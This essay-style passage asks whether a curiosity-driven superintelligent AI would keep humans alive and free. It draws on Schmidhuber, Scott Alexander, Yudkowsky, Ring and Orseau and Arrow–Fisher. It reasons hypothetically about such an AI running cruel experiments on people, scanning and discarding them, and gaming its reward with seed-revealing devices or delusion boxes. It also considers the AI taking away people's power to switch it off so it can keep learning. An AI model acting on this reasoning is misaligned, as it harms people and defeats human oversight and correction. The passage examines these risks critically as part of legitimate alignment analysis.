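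What counts as noise also depends on what the observer can measure. Sivak and colleagues treat conception in a given month as partly random, but note that better biological knowledge might explain some of the variation. Using that knowledge could require measurements of individual cycles and cells that will probably never be available. A more capable AI with better instruments might be able to learn some of what is now noise. Current scores therefore don't set a firm limit on how much it could learn about a person, though it might still find little.

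### Prediction without explanation

An AI might predict people well without knowing why they act as they do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition because it specifies no mechanism that could produce people's choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives the example of a task in which a person's first choice usually leads to a particular second choice, which may bring a reward. Some people plan using what they know about where each first choice leads, while others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduces the mix of these strategies among participants but has no explicit mechanism for planning the first choice.

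Critics have also suspected that such models take shortcuts, like ignoring the task and continuing the pattern in a person's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet tested this by replacing what participants saw and were told with placeholders such as "a shape". On average, their models then did worse than guessing at random, so they must have been using that information. Oh and Gobet still don't regard the models as theories of how people think.

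Whether a missing explanation would interest an AI depends on what the AI is rewarded for. An AI rewarded only for better predictions gains nothing from an explanation that leaves its predictions unchanged, but one rewarded for compression progress could gain a lot. With one of Oh and Gobet's models, all 10.7 million choices would fit into roughly a megabyte, but even their 0.6-billion-parameter model takes up about a gigabyte. A theory a few pages long that predicted the choices equally well would save nearly all of that space, unless the AI needed the model for something else.

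A good predictor can also help researchers find better explanations. Oh and Gobet describe a 2021 study in which a neural network, trained on about 13,000 risky-choice problems, captured patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed. An AI that had learned to predict people might therefore become interested in them again while it worked out why its predictions succeeded. In Schmidhuber's theory, this interest would also fade once the AI stopped finding shorter explanations.

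### What makes a source open-ended?

Even an AI that understood everyone alive today could stay interested in humanity if people kept doing things it could learn from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) formally defines a source that an observer can always keep learning from. The source produces a series of artifacts, such as songs or scientific papers. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer tries to predict a later one, number T, with error ℓ(t, T). E stands for the average over chance.

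The source is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later artifact T′ for which

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The first condition means that the observer can always find a later artifact that is harder to predict. The second means that seeing more of the series always makes a given later artifact easier to predict. A source that meets both is open-ended for that observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student following a laboratory's papers. The later papers may be far beyond what the student could have imagined at the start, but reading the earlier ones makes them easier to anticipate.

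Static stops being novel once the observer has learned that it is static. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels stays surprising, but it isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help predict the next one. The coin of unknown bias isn't novel either, since a learner can predict the millionth flip as well as the next one. But the flips forever provide a little information about the bias, so a source can keep a learner slightly interested without being open-ended.

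Whether something is open-ended depends on the observer. In one illustration, a system keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, but a student of aerospace engineering finds them new and learnable. A superintelligent alien might understand them all and find nothing new in them. Similarly, an oracle that knew the perfect strategy for Go would find no strategy novel, even one that impressed human players.

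Greater ability can also let a system learn from the same source for longer. A person who read harder and harder Wikipedia articles would eventually forget the earlier ones and so find the later ones harder to follow. An AI with a better memory could keep learning. An advanced AI might therefore run out of things to learn from people's simpler activities long before a human would, but keep finding patterns in the whole of human history after any human had stopped being able to.

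### The future of a culture

Human culture probably meets both conditions, even for a very capable AI. Someone in 1900 would have found the music of 2000 harder to predict than the music of 1910, and someone who had listened until 1990 could have predicted the music of 2000 much better. An AI would make smaller errors, but small chance events would still add up and make the distant future harder to predict than the near future.

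But a source can meet the definition without offering anything new to understand. Suppose the average length of skirts changes each year by a random amount, with a typical size of σ. An observer who knows the length in year t can do no better than predict the same length for year T. The expected squared error is then

(T − t) · σ²

The error in predicting skirt length at time T grows as T moves further into the future and shrinks as the observer sees more years. Skirt length is therefore both novel and learnable, even though the observer may have known the rule from the beginning. Averaging over chance doesn't remove the effect of noise here, contrary to what Hughes and colleagues expect, because the noise accumulates.

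As with the coin that someone keeps swapping, an agent that already knew the rule would keep looking only if it cared about the latest length. Humanity's future would offer deeper discoveries only if people kept changing according to new, learnable patterns.

Forecasting tests provide little evidence about this. Vivalt notes that AI has been outperforming humans at forecasting geopolitical events, but someone has to name an event before anyone can forecast it. A forecaster can estimate the chance that a parliament will pass a bill by June without being able to think of a kind of law that nobody has proposed. Good results on such questions show that an AI can anticipate developments people already have in mind, but these are only part of a culture's future.

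### People who react to predictions

People can change their behaviour when they learn what someone expects of them. If an AI tells a diner that she will order soup, she can order salad to prove it wrong. If she is determined to defy the AI, no prediction it announces will be right. But she may still be easy to predict, because the AI could predict the salad without telling her.

A public prediction can be right even though people react to it. Suppose that when an AI forecasts that x% of drivers will take a bridge, (80 − 0.6x)% of them do, because some drivers want to avoid a jam. A forecast of 50% would be right, since 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50. To find that number, the AI has to learn how strongly drivers react. Once it has, it learns nothing new from their reactions.

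People's reactions could stay interesting if people kept finding new ways to respond. Hughes and colleagues point out that when several agents learn from one another, the best strategy for each keeps changing, possibly forever. But an AI far more capable than its human opponents might also predict how they adapt, as an expert chess player can predict a beginner's new plan.

### When AI makes most of what is new

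AI may eventually write most new songs, prove most new theorems and invent most new games. Culture could then remain open-ended even if people contributed little. An AI looking for novelty might learn more from other AIs, or from its own work, than from people. Hughes and colleagues describe the Go program AlphaGo as an observer of itself, because it improved by learning from new strategies that arose when it played itself.

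AI's inventions could also lead people to do new things. Go players studied AlphaGo's moves and learned to play better against it. Such changes would put people in situations that no earlier data covered, which is where Oh and Gobet's models still had the most room for improvement. But an AI that caused the change might already have a good idea of how people would respond. Humans would stay interesting for longer if they surprised the AI with their own inventions as well as their reactions to its inventions.

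### Are humans a finite, logarithmic or power-law source?

Oh and Gobet's measurements allow a rough comparison with the kinds of source that Bialek and colleagues described. For a logarithmic source such as the coin, the gain in accuracy from doubling the data eventually halves with each further doubling. In Oh and Gobet's experiment, the gain took three doublings to halve, from 0.016 to 0.008 nats. This slower decline fits a power law in which the total learned grows roughly as n^0.67. But a logarithmic source with a very large number of unknown parameters could look the same until the learner had much more data.

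These are tentative classifications for the different things an AI might try to predict about humans:

| What the AI predicts | Most plausible class | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in familiar experiments | Power law so far, perhaps logarithmic or finite later | Moderate | Each doubling of the data helps less, and the experiments don't change |
| One person's answers | Logarithmic while their views stay the same | Low to moderate | A short part of an interview provides most of the benefit |
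| One person's life | Finite | High that it is finite, low about how much is learnable | A life ends, and much of it may depend on chance |
| The future of a culture | Power law, and possibly open-ended | Low | English text seems to follow a power law, but cultural change could be mostly random drift |

New people make little difference to this. As with the swapped coins, an AI interested in individuals could learn something from each new person, but one interested only in understanding people in general would learn less and less.

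Humanity as a whole most plausibly resembles a power-law source. An AI would then learn less and less from each observation but would never run out of things to learn. The main evidence comes from English text and people's choices in experiments, which cover only a small part of human life. Nobody has tested the idea with an observer far more capable than humans.

Such an observer might also use up the existing material quickly, because an AI can read faster than people write. After that, it could learn only from new records as people produced them. If the total amount learned grew as √n, where n is the amount of records, and the records grew by 2% a year, the AI's knowledge of humanity would grow by about 1% a year.

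## Could a curious AI learn more without living, free humans?

A curious AI could probably learn more without living, free humans. It could stay interested in humans forever and still prefer to study captives, brain scans or simulations. If its reward were compression progress, it could also get far more reward from a machine that set it pointless puzzles than from people. Its best reason to leave people free would be that they behave differently when someone interferes with them, but that would also be a reason not to help them, since helping is a form of interference.

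An AI's interest in humans protects them only if the AI keeps them around to study and does not harm them in the process. Either condition can fail even if the AI never loses interest.

### Why interest rarely helps the fruit fly

Scott Alexander's objection to Musk on Astral Codex Ten starts with fruit flies. Many scientists are fascinated by them, but the flies rarely benefit from that interest. Geneticists have bred them in bottles for more than a century. To find out what a gene does, they often disable it and see what goes wrong with the fly.

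The same method would work on people. Suppose an AI wants to know whether loneliness makes people ill. If it only watches, it may find that lonely people are ill more often, but the illness could have come first. It could get an answer much sooner by isolating a few thousand randomly chosen people. Human researchers don't do this because it would be cruel, but an AI motivated only by curiosity would have no such reason to hold back.

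Alexander suggests that an AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing. Or it might find both interesting, and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. An even split is in fact good experimental design. If people vary equally in both groups, the uncertainty of a comparison between them is

σ · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where σ is the typical variation between people, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With 500 people in each group, the uncertainty is 0.063σ. With 990 in one group and 10 in the other, it is about 0.32σ, five times as large. But the AI wouldn't need half of humanity. With 10,000 people in each group, the uncertainty is already down to 0.014σ, and billions more would add almost nothing to the answer. An AI with one question might harm only a few thousand people, but it could have a great many questions.

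An AI interested in happiness might also lose interest in it while staying interested in humans. Alexander points out that scientists have occasionally kept colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before drowning.

The AI might be interested in only one part of people. In one of Alexander's examples, the hardest thing to predict about humans is how their fingerprints form, while their food culture can be predicted from a few taste receptors. The AI then grows a trillion fingers in vats and feeds people sludge. An AI rewarded for prediction error would keep earning reward this way, because fingerprints depend partly on chance events in the womb and so can't be fully predicted. An AI rewarded for learning progress would stop growing fingers once it understood how the ridges form.

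### What captivity would spoil

The best reply to the fruit-fly objection is that a free society provides information a laboratory can't. Biologists who kept unrelated wolves together in captivity saw them fight for rank, and for decades many people believed wild packs worked the same way. Most wild packs turned out to be families, led by the parents. An AI that kept humans in tanks would likewise learn mainly how captive humans behave. To learn how free humans start religions, run markets or bring up children, it would have to leave at least some of them alone.

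This reply supports something like the chimpanzee reserve in Musk's comparison. But helping a society disturbs it as much as harming it does. A field biologist who wants to know how wolves survive the winter doesn't feed the hungry ones, and an AI that wanted natural data about epidemics wouldn't hand out a cure. The AI might even have to hide, because people would probably behave differently if they knew a superintelligence was watching them.

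The reply also doesn't show that everyone would be safe, because the AI might need only one undisturbed society for comparison and could experiment on the rest of humanity. Keeping several free societies would help it somewhat, since one accident could change the history of a whole continent. But the AI would gain less from each additional society as it learned what free societies have in common.

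### Scans and simulations

Alexander also doubts that studying an intact society is efficient. An AI might dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles, and then simulate humans in any situation it liked. If detailed simulations required too many resources, it could use crude ones, like the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals because they were inconvenient, and then simulate a trillion other kinds of intelligent being.

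Alexander doesn't know whether simulated humans would be conscious, and expects the AI wouldn't care. If they were conscious, the fruit-fly objection would apply to them too, and the AI could make as many as its computers could run.

A simulation can be wrong if its assumptions are wrong, so the AI would have to check it against real people. Suppose two simulations give the same results for everything people have done so far but predict different reactions to a drug that removes the need for sleep. To find out which is right, the AI would have to give the drug to some people and watch, because running the simulations again can't settle it. Such checks matter most in new situations, where models of human choices still make many avoidable errors.

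But checks don't require eight billion people. The AI would need a random sample of about 9,600 people to estimate what share of a population would take the drug, to within one percentage point 95% of the time, however large the population was. Other questions, such as whether a language will split in two or a currency will collapse, would require a whole society, and because such events are rare, the AI might have to watch for centuries. Even so, each check that confirmed its predictions would give the AI less reason to make another.

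A perfect scan would weaken the reply further. If the AI had copied every relevant detail of people and their surroundings, it could simulate them without guessing how humans behave. It could run the next century a thousand times and learn the range of possible outcomes, but not which one would happen, because small chance events would soon make the real world differ from every copy.

Musk's argument depends on the AI caring about that difference, since he expects it to want to see where humanity goes. An AI curious about the actual future of these particular people would lose what it wanted by destroying them. But an AI curious about humans might instead be interested in the general laws of human behaviour, and it could learn more about those from a thousand simulated centuries than from one real century.

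Any simulation is also limited to what follows from its program and starting data, so an ideal learner with unlimited computing power would gain no information from running it. A real AI would learn what its own knowledge implied, much as a chess player learns by working through a position. But it wouldn't find mistakes in that knowledge until it looked at the world again.

### More interesting minds

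Even an AI that wanted to study living minds might not choose human ones. Alexander isn't sure whether humans are more interesting than intelligent lizard-people would be, but he thinks that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, the lizard-people would start to look more attractive. This objection is stronger than the claim that some other species would be more complex than humans, because the lizard-people would only have to be less familiar.

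Schmidhuber has a different reason to expect very intelligent AIs to be interested mainly in one another. FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* collects some of the answers he gave Reddit users in 2015. He thinks that people and animals are mostly interested in those they can compete and cooperate with. For example, politicians watch other politicians, and children watch children their own age. By the same reasoning, very intelligent AIs would be about as interested in humans as humans are in ants.

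Schmidhuber meant this to be reassuring, because people don't try to exterminate ants, except the few that invade their homes. But his pattern has exceptions, since an entomologist is interested in ants without hoping to compete or cooperate with them. An AI with that kind of interest in humans might well confine them to study them, as an entomologist might keep ants in a glass box.

### A machine for making discoveries

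Alexander suspects that for most formal definitions of curiosity, something people would find very boring satisfies the definition better than anything they value. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already given an example for compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where Schmidhuber gave a talk on it as the principle behind science and art. In the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky told him that an AI with this goal could do better by building something that encrypts data with a secret key and then reveals the key.

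Yudkowsky retold the exchange in a 2016 lecture, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. In his example, the data might be just a row of 1s. Once encrypted, they look random, and the AI has to store every digit. When it gets the key, it can compress the whole record to almost nothing.

If Anyone Builds It's *Taking the AI’s Perspective*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes the same idea with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short number, the seed, into a long string that looks random. Here is how it could work with a seed of 256 bits:

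1. The device picks a seed at random and keeps it secret.
2. It expands the seed into a million bits and shows them to the AI. The AI finds no pattern and stores all of them.
3. The device reveals the seed. The AI can now replace the million bits with the seed and the generator program.

Ignoring the length of the generator, the AI's compression progress is

1,000,000 − 256 = 999,744 bits

The AI has to store the generator only once, so it can earn the same reward again each time the device picks another seed. Llama 2 saved about 7.3 billion bits when compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia, not counting the size of the model. The device would match that with about 7,300 seeds, which would take about two hours at one seed a second. The AI could also build as many devices as it liked.

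The device is like the red boxes in Schmidhuber's example, except that the AI can make the boxes itself. His theory allows this, since he defines curiosity as a desire to create or discover new regularities and expects an agent to lose interest in a subject when progress on something else is easier. People would tire of the device after a few rounds because they would know exactly what was coming. The AI's reward would never fade, because under his formula it depends only on the bits saved.

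### How the other measures treat the device

A reward for information gain would be at most 256 bits, however long the string is, because the AI starts with 256 bits of uncertainty about which of 2²⁵⁶ equally likely seeds the device will reveal. The reward for compression progress is about 3,900 times as large.

| What the AI is rewarded for | Reward from each new seed, once the AI knows the generator |
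|---|---|
| Compression progress | 999,744 bits |
| Information gain about every particular fact, including the seed | 256 bits |
| Information gain about the rules the world follows | 0 |
| Learning progress, measured by falling errors on new strings | 0 |

The last row is zero because the AI gets no better at predicting the next string before that string's seed is revealed. The robots that Oudeyer and colleagues built would turn to a different activity.

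An AI that valued every particular fact would gain little from 256 bits, since it could toss a million coins and learn a million facts of one bit each. An AI interested only in rules would ignore both the coins and the device, but once it knew the rules people followed, it would have no use for particular people either. If designers wanted an AI that cared about the facts of human lives and not about coin tosses, they would have to build in a preference for humans. Any protection this gave people would come from that preference rather than from curiosity.

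### Does running time save the theory?

Looks analysed a version of the device that he credits to Steve Rayhawk, in which a seed of n bits produces 2ⁿ bits of output. Each additional bit in the seed doubles the output, so the gain has no upper limit. A 30-bit seed would produce about a billion bits, but it would be a bad choice because an AI could try all the billion or so possible seeds instead of waiting for the answer.

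Looks found that the reward depends on how the AI counts running time. If it counts only the length of a description, and not how long the description takes to run, it doesn't need the seed. It can describe the million bits with a short program that tries every seed until one produces the first few hundred bits of the record. The program has to store only those few hundred bits of the record, so the AI gains little when the device reveals the seed.

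One version of Schmidhuber's theory counts each doubling of running time as one bit. Trying 2²⁵⁶ seeds would then count as about 256 bits, roughly the same as storing the seed. Looks calculates that revealing an n-bit seed would save at most about log₂ n bits, which is 8 bits for a 256-bit seed.

Neither case describes an AI that could exist. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible seeds, and no computer could try them all. A real AI would probably have to keep the million bits until the device revealed the seed, and would then get nearly the full reward. Schmidhuber intended his theory for agents with limited computing power, and Looks concludes that the objection applies to exactly those agents.

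The device would lose its appeal if Looks's weight, which measures how much data matter, were zero for pseudorandom strings. But someone has to choose the weights in advance, and the AI might then look for the next-easiest source of bits that they don't rule out. For example, an AI with a high weight for images of human faces might build a device that generates them.

### Has Schmidhuber replied?

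Schmidhuber seems not to have published an answer to the objection. He knew of it, because Yudkowsky raised it with him in person, and Looks thanks him for helpful discussions. He doesn't mention it in the 2011 interview *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber don't address it in their 2026 paper on interestingness.

Yudkowsky says Schmidhuber thought he had found the one goal that would make AI safe, and the online supplement says he predicted that AIs will by default be fascinated by humans and protect them. Schmidhuber's own statements are less hopeful. In the 2011 interview, he repeated his view that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed", because people will give AIs many different goals. He expected competition to determine which goals spread, and the survivors to decide afterwards which values had been good. In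 2015 he said AIs would be interested mostly in one another. The device is a good objection to the idea that compression progress would lead an AI to keep humans for their science and art, but it doesn't refute his predictions in those interviews.

One possible reply draws on Schmidhuber's 2008 work, where he wrote that many systems aim to solve external problems as well as satisfy their curiosity. He recommended curiosity because he assumed that a better explanation of the past helps an agent predict the future and solve those problems sooner. A revealed seed helps an agent predict only the output of one device, so an AI with work to do would have a reason to stop playing. This reply makes curiosity safer only if the work is safe, and it means giving up the idea that curiosity alone would protect anyone.

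Another possible reply comes from Herrmann and Schmidhuber, who write that each discovery about nature uncovers a new layer of puzzles, whereas the device has only one. They also warn that a language model trained naively on its own output gradually loses quality, a problem called model collapse. An AI that wanted to keep learning might therefore need a source outside itself, and humanity would be a rich one.

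But compression progress is measured in bits, whatever layer they come from, and a shallow source can provide them faster than a deep one. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also name artificial things that seem to have the same depth as nature. One is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape produced by a one-line formula. Another is the Game of Life, in which simple rules for switching squares on and off produce patterns that move, grow and copy themselves. Both require a computer but no people. Herrmann and Schmidhuber aim to build a system that creates its own problems and learns from them without human help. The closer anyone gets to that goal, the less such an AI will need humans as a source of new material.

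### Would a knowledge-seeking agent deceive itself?

An AI could also skip the device and feed false data straight into its own sensors. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace what it would have observed with anything it likes. They considered what four idealized agents would do with it:

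- An agent that maximizes a reward signal sets the signal to its maximum. If it could otherwise expect half the maximum, it starts using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.
- An agent with a goal gives itself the observations it would have if it had reached the goal, provided that this is quicker than reaching it.
- An agent that wants to predict its observations makes them simple and repetitive, which amounts to building itself a dark room.
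- An agent that wants knowledge mostly leaves the box alone.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Suppose it programs the box to show a war on Mars. It would see the same pictures in every world that contains such a box, whatever was happening on Mars, so the pictures wouldn't help it tell those worlds apart. To learn more, it has to let real observations through. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the most suitable design for a general AI.

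This is the best support for the reply that self-made puzzles teach an AI nothing about the world, but it is an argument rather than a proof, and Ring and Orseau signal this by calling their results "statements". The argument applies to an ideal agent that already knows which world it is in. They expect, but don't prove, that a learning agent would eventually behave similarly. They also assume a world without chance, so their agent, like Orseau's first one, could be drawn to static even though it wouldn't deceive itself.

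Bill Hibbard proposed another defence against self-deception, which is to calculate an agent's reward from its model of the world instead of from its raw observations. According to *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, this requires an accurate model, but an agent without one would have worse problems. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself. This defence wouldn't help against the seed-revealing device, because the device is a real object producing real data. An accurate model would include it, and an AI rewarded for compression progress would still want more such devices.

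A knowledge-seeking AI would thus keep observing the real world, including the humans in it, but it would also have a reason to control them. Ring and Orseau then considered agents whose program the world can change. Their knowledge-seeking agent has to prevent such changes, because it can't keep learning if something replaces it with a less intelligent program. People who were free to reprogram an AI or switch it off would threaten its ability to learn more, including about them.

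## When would a curious AI stop paying to keep humans?

A curious AI would stop devoting resources to keeping humans once it could learn more by using those resources for something else. It might still have plenty to learn from humans then. Humans take up land, energy and materials, and if they are free to switch the AI off, keeping them also puts its future learning at risk. The AI would have to weigh the resources and the risk against what humans could teach it.

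### A stopping rule

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of anything about real people or AIs. Suppose an AI wants only to learn, and humanity is a logarithmic source, one that follows fixed rules with d unknown parameters. The nth observation then provides about d/(2n) nats. The resources behind each observation, including whatever people need to stay alive, would provide c nats if the AI spent them elsewhere. It should stop when the two amounts are equal:

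d/(2n) = c, so n = d/(2c)

With a million parameters and c = 1, the AI stops keeping humans after 500,000 observations. With c = 0.01, it stops after 50 million. If everyone alive provided one observation a day, it would have 50 million in about nine minutes. The 500,000 is only a rough guide, because the formula is accurate only when there are many more observations than parameters.

The AI stops at 50 million observations even though it could still learn more from humans. Another 50 million would provide about 350,000 nats, but the same resources would provide 500,000 nats elsewhere. To get those 500,000 nats, the AI would need the resources humans were using, so it would have a reason to take them rather than leave humans alone.

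The stopping point depends on c much more for some sources than for others. In the table, the 500,000th observation provides 1 nat in every case, so the AI always stops there if c = 1.

| Source | Gain from the nth observation (nats) | Stops at, if c = 1 | Stops at, if c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | e^(1 − n/500,000) | 500,000 | 2.8 million |
| Logarithmic | 500,000/n | 500,000 | 50 million |
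| Power law | √(500,000/n) | 500,000 | 5 billion |

If keeping humans took a hundredth of the resources, the AI would study them for less than six times as long if they are a finite source, but 10,000 times as long if they are a power-law source. In the finite case, before that reduction, the AI stops with about 37% of what it could have learned still unlearned. Humanity as a whole most plausibly resembles a power-law source, so the resources needed to keep people could matter more than how interesting they are. But if keeping them takes any fixed amount of resources above zero, the AI still stops eventually.

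A faster AI would not necessarily lose interest sooner. If it makes v observations a second of a logarithmic source, it has made vt of them after t seconds, and its rate of learning is

v · d/(2vt) = d/(2t) nats per second

Studying humans faster doesn't change how long the AI keeps them, because it gets through the easy discoveries sooner. If keeping humans means giving up C nats per second of learning elsewhere, the AI stops after d/(2C) seconds at any speed. But an AI that was ten times as fast at everything would learn ten times as much elsewhere, so C would be ten times as large and it would keep humans for a tenth of the time. Greater ability would prolong the study only if it let the AI find more new structure in people than in its other subjects.

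### Does the price stay the same?

The stopping rule assumes that c is constant, but the AI's other subjects may also become less rewarding as it learns about them. If they are all logarithmic sources, the AI learns most by dividing its resources among subjects in proportion to how many parameters each has, and it never drops any completely.

This is the most favorable case for Musk's argument, because humans would only have to be a tiny part of what interested the AI. Earth receives half a billionth of the Sun's energy. If humans had a million parameters, they would be worth that energy as long as everything else the AI could study with the rest had fewer than about 2 × 10¹⁵ parameters.

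The calculation fails if the AI has an alternative that never runs out. For an AI rewarded for compression progress, a device that reveals the seeds of random-looking strings would give the same reward every time, so c would never fall.

Sunlight may also be the smallest part of what the AI gives up by keeping humans. Suppose it expects to learn 10¹⁵ nats in its future and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that people will switch it off for good. Leaving them able to do so means an expected loss of a billion nats a year. The AI could avoid most of that loss by taking away people's control over it, so the risk of being switched off is a stronger reason to confine people than to kill them.

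Other AIs could also make humans harder to keep. If many AIs compete, as Schmidhuber expects in Scientific American, one that found humans interesting might have to defend them against a rival trying to use Earth for something else. Defending them could take far more resources than the sunlight they used, and the more the AI already knew about them, the less reason it would have to do it.

### The value of waiting

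The best argument for lasting protection comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be. A government that leaves a canyon alone can still build a dam there later, but it can't restore the canyon after flooding it. If the government expects to know more later, leaving the canyon alone has an additional value, which economists call quasi-option value, even if the government isn't averse to risk.

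A learner that can't foresee its own questions is in a similar position. Nineteenth-century collectors gathered birds' eggs without thinking of pesticides. In the 1960s, scientists compared those eggs with newer ones and found that shells had become thinner since farmers began using DDT. An AI that destroyed humanity might discover a century later that it needed to ask people something.

Suppose an AI would gain 10 units of knowledge per century by using Earth's resources elsewhere, while living humans would provide 8 units this century. Next century, there is a 20% chance that a new question will arise and humans will provide 40 units, and otherwise they will provide nothing. That again averages 8 units, so using the resources elsewhere looks better in both centuries.

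| Plan | This century | Next century, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the resources elsewhere now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Keep humans for both centuries | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Keep humans now, and use the resources elsewhere next century whatever happens | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Keep humans now, and decide next century | 8 | 16 | 24 |

The last plan is the best because the AI keeps humans next century only if the question comes up (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16). Being able to decide later is worth 6 units (24 − 18). This is the quasi-option value, and in this example it is enough for the AI to keep humans for a century.

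If the chance of a new question is below one in fifteen, the AI does better by using the resources elsewhere now. An AI that waited and found no new questions would have reason to lower its estimate of that chance. Suppose it starts at 50% and updates like the learner with the coin of unknown bias, so that after n centuries without a new question it puts the chance at 1/(n + 2). If it repeated the same two-century comparison each time, it would stop waiting after 14 centuries.

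### When is a scan enough?

Waiting is valuable only if the AI would lose something it couldn't replace. Suppose it has records and brain scans that could provide a share s of what living humans would teach it about the new question. It can then use Earth's resources elsewhere and still expect

20 + 0.2 × 40 × s = 20 + 8s

At s = 0.5, this equals the 24 units from waiting. So in this example, the AI would have no reason to keep living people if scans were half as good.

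The egg collections show how hard it is to judge how useful the scans would be. Scientists used the old eggs, which were dead specimens, to answer a question that no collector had asked. But they could do this only because birds were still laying eggs to compare them with. Scans would probably be least useful for questions about how people would respond to something new.

The AI could keep a small population to answer questions about new situations. If this took 1% of Earth's resources and the small population could provide at least 53% of the answers, the AI would do better than by keeping everyone. Ten thousand people would be enough for many medical questions and would probably need much less than 1%.

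But a small population couldn't preserve everything. There are about 7,000 living languages, and 10,000 people couldn't keep most of them in everyday use, or preserve the world's cities, religions and markets. If the AI can't tell which of these it will want to study, quasi-option value gives it a reason to keep humanity large and varied. This is the best case for preserving a whole civilization out of curiosity, but it weakens as the AI records more and gets better at guessing what it will want to know.

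Quasi-option value gives a curious AI a good reason not to destroy humanity in a hurry, but little reason to look after people, since keeping the option open only requires that they remain available. Seed banks preserve crop varieties by freezing the seeds, and no farmer has to grow them in the meantime. An AI might similarly freeze human embryos along with instructions for raising children in different cultures. If it later wanted a free society, it could try to regrow one, though it might not get the same kind of society back.

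Musk's idea of humans as a backup, which Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* also describes, is a better reason to keep humanity thriving. A backup has to work without the AI, so it would need its own farms, factories and engineers. Frozen embryos would be useless if the machines meant to thaw them had failed. But the AI would be keeping people because they're useful rather than because they're interesting, and it might find that several independently designed AIs made a better backup.

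### Designs that could make protection last

If designers want the AI to keep humans permanently, they can add something to the value of each observation that does not shrink as the AI learns. Call it b. The AI then keeps humans as long as

d/(2n) + b > c

The learning term, d/(2n), tends to zero as n grows. So in the long run, humans are safe only if b is at least as large as c, however interesting they were at first.

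One candidate for b is a novelty bonus that renews itself, like the one that led game-playing agents to revisit familiar rooms. But the AI would also get this bonus from its other activities, so c would rise along with b.

Designers could instead reward the AI only for new things that humans do, whether or not it learned anything from them. It would then need living people, and probably many different ones. But wars and panics would also count as new, and the AI could cause them. Designers might exclude anything the AI had caused, but the AI would then have to work out what people would have done without it.

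The AI could also care about people's welfare, which would protect them even once it could predict them well, because how well someone's life is going doesn't depend on whether the AI can predict it. Suppose the model added 0.02 nats to the value of each observation to represent concern for the people observed. An AI that keeps humans as long as each observation is worth at least 0.01 nats would then never abandon them.

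That much concern would not protect people from experiments, though. Early in the study, when the AI could learn a whole nat from one more observation, 0.02 nats of concern would hardly influence its choices. Its experiments would endanger people most while it was most curious, and the risk of it abandoning them would be greatest after it had lost interest. To protect people from its experiments, the AI would need either concern that outweighed its curiosity at its strongest or limits that no amount of learning could override. Ethics committees set such limits when they forbid certain experiments on people, however informative the results would be.

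Designers would also have to specify what they want the AI to protect. Musk recalls HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in Huxiu's adaptation of his October 2026 interview. HAL was ordered to take the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and concluded that it could do both by delivering them dead. Musk uses the story to argue against training an AI to believe contradictory things. But an AI ordered to "preserve humanity" could make a similar mistake even without a contradiction, by keeping everyone frozen.

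*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) proposes an AI that is uncertain about its true objective instead of having a fixed one. If its objective is to give people what they want, it has a reason to study them, ask questions and accept correction. Its curiosity could fade once it understood their wishes, but it would still have to act on them. That objective is therefore a better basis for lasting protection than interest. But the AI would have less reason to accept correction as it became more certain, which would be dangerous if it had misunderstood what people wanted.

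### Maximizing freedom of action

In Huxiu's adaptation of his December 2026 interview with Tablet, Musk says somebody at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico years earlier suggested that AI should aim to maximize humanity's freedom of action, so that people could do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't harm others. He calls this a good idea. He also says his favorite future is the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent AIs are friendly guardians who help people flourish.

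An AI with this goal would still have a reason to keep people as it came to understand them. A woman who can choose among eight jobs has 3 bits of freedom (log₂ 8), even if the AI knows which one she will take. This measure resembles empowerment, the drive Salge and colleagues gave their artificial agents, but it counts people's options instead of the AI's.

The goal would still need a careful definition. If the AI added up everyone's bits, one person with 1,024 options and another with a single option would have 10 bits between them, the same as two people with 32 options each, so the goal would not favor the more equal arrangement. The woman would still have 3 bits of freedom even if all eight jobs were miserable. The AI would also need a definition of what counts as harming others, which people have long argued about.

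Musk himself has warned about simple goals. In a Werner Herzog documentary, he imagined a hedge fund that tells its AI to maximize the value of its portfolio. The AI bets against consumer companies, buys shares in defence companies and starts a war (Fortune, 2016). He said a badly thought-out goal could have a bad outcome even if the intent behind it was benign. His warning applies at least as much to curiosity as to freedom of action.

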